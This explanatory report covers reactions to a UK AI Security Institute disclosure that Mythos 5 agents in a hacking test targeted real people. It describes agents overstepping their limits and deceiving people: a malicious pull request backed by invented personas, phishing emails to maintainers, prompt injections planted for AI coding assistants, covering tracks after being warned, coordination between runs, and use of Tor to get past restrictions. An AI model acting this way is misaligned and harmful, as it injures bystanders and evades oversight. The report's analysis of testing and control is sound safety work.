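# Reactions to the UK AI Security Institute's August 2026 report on AI agents that targeted real people

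## What the institute disclosed on 4 August 2026

On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had targeted real people and organisations on the open internet during one of its own hacking exercises. AISI is the British government body that tests the most advanced AI models. Much of its work is pre-deployment testing, which checks models for dangerous abilities or conduct before release. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that works through many steps towards a goal with little human involvement. Nearly all of the conduct came from agents built on Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, and a little came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented people to vouch for it.

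The facts come mostly from two documents AISI published that day, the blog post *Incident Report* (2026) and the 35-page technical report *Security Incident INC-2026-07-28-01*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the technical report's main passages on a personal blog the next morning. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as Dunton (2026) noted in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, although some press coverage put it under the Cabinet Office.

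### The test

AISI measures hacking skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks modelled on real-world systems, so that an agent can break in without hurting anyone. The agent gets a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works on its own. At least one of these runs lasted more than a day.

OpenAI (2026) described this task in its own statement on 4 August. AISI told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts in a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the "flag" is a hidden piece of data. They had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt, or the agents' initial written instructions, named the networks they could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. It contained no rules about what they could do on the open internet.

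AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions of a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters, separate from the model, that detect and block dangerous hacking requests or outputs. These classifiers are one kind of guardrail, a term for any limit on a model's behaviour, including instructions and training to refuse.

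Both choices follow from the purpose of a capability test. If a filter blocks every hacking request, the tester learns how good the filter is but very little about what the model could do for someone who had got round it. AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, and it described both settings as common practice in the field. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the institute's other systems, which protected AISI from the agents but did not protect anyone else on the internet.

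### The numbers

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models to compare an existing range with a new one. Each run was one complete attempt by one agent. In 10 of the runs, AISI found a total of 19 "unsanctioned actions", its term for acts by an agent outside the scope of the test. All 19 actions occurred between 25 and 28 July.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
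|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

Anthropic gave the same figure of nine runs out of 43 in October, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The percentages are poor evidence of how often each model tends to go wrong, so they do not establish that Mythos 5 does so one time in five. Even if every run had been independent, counts this small would fit a wide range of underlying rates. The usual 95 per cent interval is roughly 11 to 35 per cent for Mythos 5, and from under 1 to about 15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

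Some agents found and used accounts that other agents had left behind, so the runs were not independent, and one agent's trespass made the next one easier. One of the two GPT-5.6 Sol actions, for example, involved a login credential that another company's agent had left in public view.

The actions also cluster within runs. AISI warned that the 19 cases were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. A commenter who had read the technical report, writing under the security technologist Bruce Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), counted seven of the 17 Mythos 5 actions in one run, which leaves ten across the other eight affected runs. The difference between the two models may well be real, but data like these are not enough to determine its size.

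### What the agents did

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub, a website where developers share open-source software, for words connected with its task. Anyone can read the code of open-source software and propose changes, which the software's maintainers accept or reject. The agent found an unrelated project and apparently mistook it for part of the test. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, which is an attempt to harm software users by corrupting a component their software depends on.

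The agent submitted a proposed change (a "pull request") containing hidden malicious code. It looked up the maintainers' public profiles and created false identities to press for approval. Deceiving or pressuring people into granting access or approval is called social engineering, and human hackers often use it.

A GitHub user, whom SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies as a student, publicly warned that the code was malware. Commentators most readily quoted the agent's response to this warning. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reported that the agent rewrote the history of its code to remove the evidence, claimed that the malicious part had got in by accident, and posted further endorsements from accounts it controlled, timed to look like independent feedback. AISI added that the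 agent had considered adopting a new identity and continuing. The maintainer refused the change. A timeline in the technical report covers 34.5 hours.

The same agent also emailed both maintainers under invented names and sent files through an online transfer service to try to get them, or the AI coding tools they used, to run malicious code. AISI said it had never before observed a model targeting real people with social engineering.

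In some of the attempts, the agent bypassed people and planted hidden instructions where, by its own reasoning, other AI systems might find them and carry them out. This technique, called prompt injection, works because an AI coding assistant that reads a bug report, for example, may treat a command buried in the text as one from its user.

AISI also found agents from separate runs cooperating, which it had not expected. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with any other agent working on the same challenge, with directions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used these. According to The Record, one agent wrote rules of engagement for the others, advised them on how to avoid using up their shared request allowance, and asked them to pass on any solutions.

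The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions seem minor by comparison, and by OpenAI's description neither involved deceiving a person. In one, the agent used the abandoned credential to probe for a way into the simulated network and registered accounts with outside service providers. In the other, it exposed a server on its own machine, which held attack code meant for the range, to the public internet. The set-up did not work, and OpenAI reported no evidence that any real system had contacted the server. AISI counted both actions as unsanctioned because the task did not require them and they involved real accounts and services outside the range.

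According to the reader on Schneier's site, Mythos 5 did not capture the flag in any of the runs in which it strayed. Alert people and the platforms' defences stopped some attempts, and in other runs the agent used up its computing allowance.

### Detection and containment

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious pull request. AISI then treated the matter as a security incident, halted the related tests and cut off its staff's access to the strongest models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

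An hour is a quick response, but it is counted from the alert, and the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. General network monitoring eventually caught it; AISI had no system that monitored the evaluation itself as it ran. The activity might have gone on much longer if the agent had not used Tor. Staff could stop the activity only after they noticed it, but because they could then shut everything down, the episode falls short of loss of control, the term for a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system.

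Over the following days AISI reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading. The Record reported that the material came to more than 212,000 messages, and that AISI had started to scan about 40,000 older test samples for similar behaviour. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service, and worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had dealt with. AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, the day before it published its report. It also said it intended to have the incident reviewed by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

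Mythos 5 produces a running text of its reasoning, which a smaller Anthropic model summarises. The technical report includes a case in which, The Record reported, the summarising model appeared to refuse to continue, with a statement that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering or the evasion of security measures. The summary then resumed. AISI took the refusal as support for the view that the main model's reasoning was deceptive. The support is weak, because the refusal shows that a second model classed the text as a plan to deceive, and the fake endorsements had already made the plan fairly plain.

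### Causes and caveats

AISI's basic explanation is that the agent did all of this to complete its task. Its blog post then gives four contributing causes. (The technical report has five possible factors, according to Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, which mentioned the disabled safeguards among its examples.)

When the agent faced a hard objective, it kept trying different approaches, including deceiving people, which nobody had instructed it to do.

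The task was also very hard, and errors in the set-up sometimes made it harder. In some runs the prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the permitted scope. According to the reader on Schneier's site, the harder of the two ranges sometimes carried the instructions for the other one. AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. But in some runs an agent went outside the permitted scope even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. These runs are probably the most useful evidence in the blog post, because they show that the faulty prompt isn't the whole explanation, though they don't show how much it contributed.

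The internet connection was also open, with no purpose-built monitoring. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and conceded that it had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

Finally, AISI had never told the agents not to engage in social engineering or use the internet against others. It wrote that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. A model is aligned if it reliably acts as intended, which includes respecting the limits on it. Alignment training is meant to give the model itself good conduct, as distinct from filters added around it. Anthropic bases part of its alignment training on a constitution, a written statement of how its models should act and why. AISI had switched off the filters, so it was relying on the models' training to keep them within bounds, without quite having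 decided to. Three of the four causes AISI gave lie mainly in the test, and critics of the test's design focused on these.

AISI wrote in its blog post that no agent escaped its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. The most serious attempts failed, and the investigation found no resulting real-world harm. AISI acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. In one case, a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI also wrote that several attempts came close to succeeding and that stopping them had depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

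In August, AISI said the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", but it could not estimate how likely such conduct would be outside a test. It had seen only a small number of events, under very specific conditions and with models in configurations that are not on sale. It also could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real. Models under test often state that the people and systems they encounter are part of the exercise, and AISI described its early evidence on this as mixed. It returned to the question in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which reported experiments in simulated copies of the test.

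AISI also promised to change its own practice. Staff would have to justify internet access for each evaluation, whereas it had previously been the default in cyber testing. AISI would build monitoring to flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happened, and add checks that a task could be solved by the intended route.

### The third disclosure in three weeks

Readers in August had already heard similar news. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) had disclosed that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had broken out of an isolated environment during an internal hacking test. The models reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched packages for them. They then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and took the answers to the test.

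That disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its evaluation runs. On 30 July, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing firm.

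Mythos 5 was responsible for one of those three incidents, so AISI's report was the second within a week to describe that model attacking real targets. The method of attack was different this time. According to The Record, AISI pointed out that neither of the earlier disclosures had involved deceiving people, and that the AI deception METR had previously documented was directed at automated graders.

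AISI started its runs, with internet access turned on, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, which makes the timing awkward. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that people had lumped together quite different failures. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic's tests had been online by accident, and AISI had opened the connection on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," Martin said.

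## The minister's argument that the attempts failed and testing must continue

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for artificial intelligence, responded on 6 August, two days after AISI's disclosure. According to a summary by SuperKalam, a website that prepares candidates for India's civil service examinations, he stressed the critical need for AI safety testing after the agents' deceptive acts. The summary doesn't quote him directly or say where he spoke. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), published the same day, describes Narayan as defending voluntary testing, but the only occasion it names is his evidence to Parliament on 8 July, before these events. He also gave an interview to the Reuters journalist Sandle on 3 August, the day before the disclosure. It remains unclear where he spoke on 6 August, and his own words are much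 better documented in September.

The minister's reasoning can be reconstructed from AISI's incident report, which had made nearly the same case. The argument is that Britain should continue testing because the agents' attempts to deceive people failed and a test revealed them. Both premises are mostly true, but the exceptions matter, and the conclusion leaves open what kind of testing should continue.

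### Whether the attempts failed

AISI called the attempts "unsuccessful" in its technical report, which did not name the people targeted. One of them, Sinan Can Demir, gave his account in an interview published by Reuters (2026) on 20 August. Reuters checked it against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time.

Demir, a 24-year-old from Konya, Turkey, studies computer science at the University of Texas at Dallas. More than 20 employers had turned him down for summer internships, so in the last week of July he was looking for open-source projects to help with so that he would have work to show the next employer. He found a proposed change to myNetwork, a network-scanning program, and warned on the project's page that it contained a hidden "malware dropper", code that installs malicious software. The agent replied that the change was harmless. It then posted as a second invented person,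 supposedly an engineer in Germany, who agreed with the first and pressed the maintainer to accept the change.

Demir began to wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to check the code, and it helped to expose another Anthropic model. SC Media reported that he also ran the code in his own sandbox. Both checks confirmed his suspicion. He stood by his warning, and the project's creator rejected the change "for security reasons".

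Demir had no authority over the project, so he could only warn the human maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's blog post credited the maintainer with catching it. Demir fits the post's description of the member of the public who opened the code in isolation, and SC Media also identifies him as a person listed under a code name in the technical report. It is unknown whether the maintainer would have spotted the trap alone, and Reuters could not reach the maintainer to ask. SC Media adds that while looking into the malicious change, Demir also found hidden instructions that the agent had planted in another of the developer's projects, aimed at the developer's AI coding assistant.

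These details make it harder to describe the attempt simply as a failure. The agent did fail to get its code into the project. But if Demir is the member of the public in AISI's report, the code ran on an outsider's equipment and did what the agent had built it to do, briefly giving the agent access to the environment where he had opened it. The agent got no further because Demir had been suspicious enough to isolate the code first.

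The deception also partly worked. Demir never doubted that he was arguing with a person until AISI contacted him. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters. The invented people shook his confidence in a correct judgment, though they didn't persuade him to drop it. Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, told Reuters that the agent had crossed from autonomous hacking into "interactive deception".

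Whether the failed attempts did harm also depends on what counts as harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry for this case, *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), classes it as a realised incident with harm to the software community rather than a hazard. The entry carries little authority, because a machine wrote it, the OECD does not present it as its official view, and it wrongly names the British laboratory as the AI's developer. Still, a student and a volunteer spent their time fighting off a government experiment that neither had agreed to join.

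Other organisations had to help clean up. GitHub told Reuters that it had suspended the fake personas under its policies on deceptive behaviour and hacking. According to SC Media, it had already suspended one of the agent's accounts during the test, and the agent appealed. AISI contacted Demir, the maintainer, GitHub and the two AI companies. The reader who summarised the technical report on Schneier's site adds that AISI promptly brought in the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's Cyber Coordination Centre and AISI's American counterpart.

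It is only somewhat reassuring that nothing worse happened, because AISI had admitted that the margin was sometimes narrow. One of the things that stopped the agents was an exhausted computing allowance, which is hardly a defence because it is a setting that a longer run or a richer operator would have removed.

The numbers also give the minister's argument little support. Ten runs went astray, and none caused harm that AISI could find. If each of those runs had a 26 per cent chance of doing serious damage, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of them did. Even if all 19 actions are generously treated as independent attacks, the same calculation can't rule out a success rate of about 15 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but this record is too short to show that.

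Attacks can also do harm with a low success rate. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a supply-chain security researcher, told Reuters that autonomous agents could greatly increase the scale of such attempts. A trick that works once in a hundred tries is a poor use of a human hacker's time, but an agent that tries it on a thousand projects can expect about ten successes. One corrupted component may then reach every user of the software that depends on it. The SolarWinds supply-chain attack, discovered in 2020, gave Russian spies sweeping access to American government networks.

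### Whether testing revealed them

In the most serious case, AISI's own account does not support the SuperKalam summary's claim that AISI successfully intercepted the agents' actions. The agent was still running when Demir posted his warning, since it then replied to him, altered its code and brought in a supporter. AISI ended every run within an hour of its first alert, so Demir very probably posted before anyone at AISI knew something was wrong.

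The government's argument for continued testing is strong here, because testing revealed something that Demir, the student, could not see. He found that the code was malicious, and AISI discovered that its author was an AI agent nobody had told to deceive anyone. Without AISI, Demir would presumably still think he had caught a human hacker. Only the people running the agent could connect the invented engineer to a particular model, read the model's stated reasoning and compare that run with 121 others.

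AISI wrote twice in its blog post that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. But if an alert programmer who was actively arguing with the agent took it for a person, other targets would probably make the same mistake and report an ordinary hacker, if they reported anything. One would therefore expect no known cases whether such activity was rare or fairly common. People outside testing can't be relied on to notice these agents, which is a better argument for testing than the failure of the attempts.

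### More testing or only safer testing

In its report, AISI defended the exercise by writing that what the agents did was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", and that it had found this behaviour in a controlled evaluation. The word "controlled" is hard to accept, because the agents were active on the open internet for up to three days before anyone at AISI noticed, and the people they approached didn't know about the evaluation.

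Irregular, the testing firm involved in Anthropic's earlier incidents, made the same argument. In a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, the firm said that the problems evaluations uncover further demonstrate "the need for rigorous testing". Irregular sells such testing, so it has a financial interest in this argument. On 6 August, the day of Narayan's remarks, Meta disclosed that a misconfiguration during another Irregular test had let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a flaw in an outside service, eWeek reported.

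An alarming test result does not by itself justify more tests. Any laboratory accident reveals something, so a tester who reasons that it does can count every failure of containment as a success of the programme. The August findings do strengthen the case for testing, because the models behaved worse than AISI had expected, which makes it more valuable to know how they behave. But the findings also raise the expected harm to outsiders from running the same test again in the same way, which weakens the case for testing with an open connection and nobody watching.

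Most of those who commented in early August favoured safer testing. Cai reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*, that the disclosure underscored the "lax state of safeguards" around the testing of agents. On the day of the disclosure, the NCSC, which advises British organisations on computer security, called for stronger safeguards and continuous oversight, according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*. OpenAI wanted the industry and outside evaluators to improve the standards for test environments as models become more capable. Irregular also asked for "more carefully controlled" environments in its statement, and none of these four proposed that testing should stop.

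Demir, by contrast, told Reuters that the experience had left him more sympathetic to the idea that the leading laboratories should be more cautious. "They need to understand it better, rather than improving it further," he said. That can be read as support for testing, but in place of further development. Narayan is not reported to have said whether development should slow while the testers catch up.

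Some of what AISI learned depended on the agents being able to reach real people, which also made the test dangerous. A sealed range with no people in it would not have shown that the agents would target them. But AISI can build imitation websites and have its own staff play the maintainers, and it did study Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the test that autumn. It also wrote in August that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Imitations take effort to build and lose some realism, so testers may sometimes need the live internet. To avoid involving outsiders unnecessarily, they should use it only when they can show that nothing else will do, and someone should watch while it is on. AISI adopted roughly this policy.

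### The statement to Parliament of 7 September

Narayan set out the government's position at length a month later, in a written statement to Parliament on 7 September (HCWS314). Written statements involve no debate. Three days earlier, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had written to ask him for an update on several AI matters, starting with the escape of OpenAI's agents in July (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

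Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, discussed the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI together. He described agents that bypassed technical controls, reached real systems, coordinated with one another (in one case, hundreds of them over several days) and tried to get real people to take actions such as uploading malicious code.

He then asked Parliament to see the incidents in context. All of them arose in testing or development, in circumstances that he said included reduced safeguards, misconfigured environments and impossible tasks.

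This summary is fair, but its treatment of AISI is bland. It doesn't mention false identities or use the word "deception", although AISI had called the deception new and Narayan himself had reportedly stressed it in August. It also omits the more reassuring half of the August argument, that the attempts had failed. The simplest explanation is that he was now covering several incidents at once, and OpenAI's agents had succeeded in breaking into Hugging Face. Narayan instead warned of "a significant risk to public safety and national security" if AI capabilities outran the means of controlling them.

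He gave one figure for how fast that might happen. In tests published in May, AISI had found that the length of hacking tasks the leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. The trend alone amounts to about fivefold growth in a year, which is discouraging for a defence that held by a narrow margin in July 2026.

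The main new funding was £115 million from the Defence Investment Plan for two programmes, one for AI biosecurity (protection against biological threats that AI could make worse) and one to enable the government to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The biosecurity programme has no direct connection with what happened in July, and Narayan did not say how much of the money would go to the other. He also listed £210 million for the security of public services, £90 million over three years for the wider economy, and a bill that would require organisations in health, energy and transport to manage cyber threats, including those that AI enables.

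He said the NCSC had published practical advice in August on deploying AI agents securely and was working on formal standards. He and the security minister would consider whether the official rules and guidance on cyber security needed strengthening for autonomous systems. AISI would supply evidence for that and was tightening its own test environments.

None of the new spending the minister named was for testing, which his statement described as work that "continues". The money was for an incident response team, which is useful after an agent has got loose, and for strengthening possible targets.

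### Best practice and the standards that victims had met

Narayan wrote in the statement that existing best practice, as advised by the NCSC, together with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He also wrote that the risk was not confined to those with weak defences, because in each incident the organisations affected "had met cyber security standards in their jurisdictions". If good practice would have prevented the incidents, it is puzzling that they happened to organisations that met the standards.

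The sentences are probably about different organisations. The earlier one refers to best practice for "keeping agentic AI operating within intended limits", which is the job of whoever runs the agent. The organisations affected are most naturally those that the agents reached, such as Hugging Face. If so, both claims can be true, because containment by the operators would have worked even though the affected organisations' ordinary defences did not always work. That would mean the operators, including AISI, were better placed than the victims to prevent the incidents, though Narayan didn't put it so bluntly.

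"Organisations affected" could also include the operators, since OpenAI's agents went through OpenAI's own systems on their way out. The claims are still compatible if the standards require less than best practice. But that would mean the standards are too low for organisations that run such agents, which is a more serious admission.

The sentence about standards fits AISI's case badly on either reading. The agent's main targets were a volunteer developer and a student who became involved by chance. It's not obvious which cyber security standards a spare-time project is supposed to meet. GitHub is an organisation, but a reader's suspicion, which no certificate covers, saved the project.

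"Almost certainly" is plausible for AISI, because an agent without an open connection can't send anyone a malicious file, and a monitor that blocked out-of-scope actions could have stopped the rest. It is a bolder claim for OpenAI, whose agents used a previously unknown flaw. Good practice can't repair such a flaw in advance, though it can limit what an intruder does after exploiting it. The NCSC advice on agents that Narayan cited also came out in August, after the July incidents, so it was not "existing" best practice when the agents ran, though he may have had older, more general advice in mind.

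If the minister is right, his claim reflects poorly on the government's own institute. AISI described its settings as common practice among evaluators. By his account, common practice fell well short of best practice, and the institute Britain had set up to understand these models had not been following the advice of Britain's own cyber agency. That strengthens the case for safer testing and makes the incidents less surprising as a finding about AI, but it doesn't support the idea that the system had worked.

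### "Good but clearly insufficient"

On 28 September Narayan went further, in an interview with Fortune at the Labour Party's annual conference. "You have to harden and build your defenses," he said, adding that the risks had only grown and that testing was "good but clearly insufficient". *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Fortune's Kamal Ahmed had asked him about Jacob Coxon, not about AISI's incident. Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic that month, had written in a very widely shared post that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

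Narayan replied that he took such worries seriously when they came from people inside the laboratories, but he did not share their conclusion. He thought it took many difficult logical steps to get from the problem to a question of human survival. His own concerns were with present risks: cyber attacks, AI tools that could increase biological and chemical dangers, and models that go beyond what people have asked of them. The last of these fairly describes what AISI had reported in August. He also said that Britain had been testing models for three years and that no other country was as well placed to do it.

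The minister apparently had not changed his mind about testing. In August he reportedly called it critical, which implies that it is necessary but not that it is enough. The September statement had already suggested that more was needed by including money for defence and incident response, and the conference remark put the same policy more sharply. He seems to have added to his position more than he reversed it, though the evidence for his August position is only a summary.

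Narayan had become less reassuring by late September. In August the government could point to failed attempts and a test that had exposed them, but now he was telling countries to prepare for the attempts that testing would not prevent. This is also slightly at odds with his interview of 3 August, in which he told Sandle that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer proved sufficient to protect the public. He had now called testing insufficient, but he named stronger defences as the remedy. He returned to the subject on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. The next day Collins (2026), in *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*, reported his warning that the country's defences would probably be breached.

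## How Anthropic and OpenAI responded

By September the minister was attributing the summer's incidents largely to the conditions of testing. Anthropic and OpenAI had given a similar explanation in the first two days after AISI's disclosure. Anthropic later published a harsh assessment, in October, based on its study of what Mythos 5 had done, but OpenAI is not known to have published a comparable study of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions.

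### The first statements

Anthropic said little in August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) published part of its statement on the day of the disclosure, and ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) published three sentences a day later. The company said AISI's report underscored "the need for a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely, and that the field needed stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments. It also said it looked forward to working with AISI while conducting its own investigation.

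In those sentences Anthropic disputed none of AISI's findings, but it did not mention the false identities or the malicious code. It discussed only how to evaluate agents, which left the impression that the evaluation was at fault. It did not say why a model with alignment training had invented people to deceive a stranger, or whether a customer's agent might do the same. Nobody could expect a company to know that within a day, and Anthropic had at least promised to investigate.

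OpenAI published a much longer statement on its website. The company accepted that its model had taken two of the 19 actions, and described both. It blamed test settings "combined with the advancing capabilities of the recent models", and stressed that AISI had lowered the safeguards and that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use. The statement referred to Anthropic only as "another lab".

OpenAI then promised to review its approach to outside testing "in the coming weeks". The review would cover how the company identifies riskier evaluations and how it judges testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also cover monitoring, the conditions for stopping a run, and how the parties notify each other when something goes wrong. OpenAI said it would bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other laboratories to work on shared practices. It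 did not promise to publish the review's results.

These promises were more concrete than Anthropic's, but they all concerned the test. OpenAI's explanation covered what its model could do and how AISI had set up the exercise, but not what the model was inclined to do. So it doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol tried somebody else's abandoned login when the task did not require it. OpenAI also did not say whether its ordinary filters would have blocked either action, so its remark about ordinary use is only mildly comforting.

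ABC News reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had also tried to trick people, but OpenAI's more detailed description doesn't support that. The closest behavior it describes is an attempt to get around an account-recovery process and a limit on requests. OpenAI is an interested party, but its description was specific enough that AISI could easily have contradicted it.

AISI had admitted, in a passage that ABC News quoted, that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". It then described novel and potentially deceptive conduct that was more severe than it had anticipated. Both companies in effect repeated the admission but left out the description of the conduct. The omission is smaller for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because OpenAI's agent is not known to have deceived anyone.

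### OpenAI's other disclosure

OpenAI's statement also covered a second incident, from a test run by Irregular, the outside firm involved in Anthropic's July disclosure. Irregular had instructed OpenAI's models to find hidden information in a simulated environment and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The target's invented name happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. It then found login details and used them to operate the site. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July and paused the tests.

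Some press coverage made the day's news sound bigger than it was. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reported that OpenAI had disclosed two more incidents on the same day as AISI's report, but one was AISI's own finding, described by OpenAI. The other was not entirely new either. Irregular explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that a single faulty scenario had caused the incidents its customers had disclosed, starting with Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July.

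That scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's database. Irregular had given the models internal addresses for the target, and they used those addresses in the vast majority of runs. In a handful of runs, they targeted the real site instead, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular said this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

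The firm argued that the incident showed nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour, because the site was poorly protected and most leading models could easily have exploited it. That is a fair point about capabilities, but it doesn't settle the question about behaviour, since the ease of a break-in doesn't explain why a few runs went outside the addresses they had been given. A factual mistake by the model still explains most of what happened, because the testers had told the models that they were offline and had picked a name that belonged to someone else.

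AISI's findings are harder to explain this way. AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, and its agents strayed in 8 per cent of runs, several hundred times Irregular's rate. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that large suggests more than an occasional mix-up over a name. However, a model in Irregular's test got into a real organisation's website, whereas the most serious attempts in AISI's test failed.

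### Anthropic before the October study

After the summer's disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from alignment failures. It rated the risk "low rather than very low" in a document accompanying two new models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had discussed in an August risk report how recent disclosures about models' behavior in hacking tests, presumably including AISI's, had made it less certain. The change is modest and the scale is coarse, but it shows that Anthropic did not see the summer's events only as a lesson about test environments.

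Anthropic also released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that the company had never bypassed the institute before. The release is somewhat inconsistent with the company's August statement that it looked forward to a partnership, although the two organisations cooperated closely on the investigation that autumn.

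On 9 September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covered the company's own earlier cases, and promised a separate study of AISI's. The paper also corrected the July disclosure, because Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set in which the models had internet access. The missed transcripts included a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. That review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

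### How Anthropic re-ran the attack

Anthropic published the promised study on 23 October. It focused on the worst of the nine affected runs, the one in which the agent tried to get malicious code into a stranger's project.

The researchers replayed that run from different points. They took the transcript, which records what the model read, reasoned and did, and cut it at a chosen moment. They then gave the model everything before the cut as though it were its own past and let it continue without real internet access. They did this many times because a model's choices vary between attempts. They could also edit the transcript first, to see whether a particular thought or fact changed what the model did next, or give the same transcript to a different model.

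*Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, summarizes the study in detail, including its main results.

| Model | Start of the replay | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Early, before the attack | None | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | Early, before the attack | Its reasoning now noted possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% |
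| Mythos 5 | Middle or late in the attack | None | Stopped by itself in 2% |
| Mythos 5 | Middle or late in the attack | The record now showed that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |
| Newer models | Before the attack | None | Began the attack in 0% to 13%, depending on the model |

Mythos 5 attacked again in 83 per cent of the replays, all of which started partway through a single run that had gone badly. The figure shows that the attack was not a fluke, but it does not measure how likely the model is to attack someone during a hacking test. In AISI's full set of 43 runs, the model strayed in nine.

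The drop to 13 per cent is probably the most informative result. Anthropic changed Mythos 5's earlier reasoning so that the model continued as if it had already thought of the harm. The drop suggests that the model could act on a concern for outsiders once it had one, and that in the real run the concern had too little weight or never arose. But the sudden remark about harm might also have made the model suspect that someone was testing it for that. AISI's parallel experiments, which changed the stated facts rather than the reasoning, produced no such drop.

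Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 continued in 95 of every 100 replays, even with evidence in the record that the developers were real. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) repeated these figures but cautioned, despite its headline, that the October findings did not show the model receiving a warning and attacking anyway in every trial. Anthropic hypothesizes that a kind of "momentum" is responsible. The word describes the pattern well but doesn't yet explain what in the model or its training makes a plan so hard to drop. It does fit the experience of Demir, the student, whose public warning during the attack changed only the agent's tactics.

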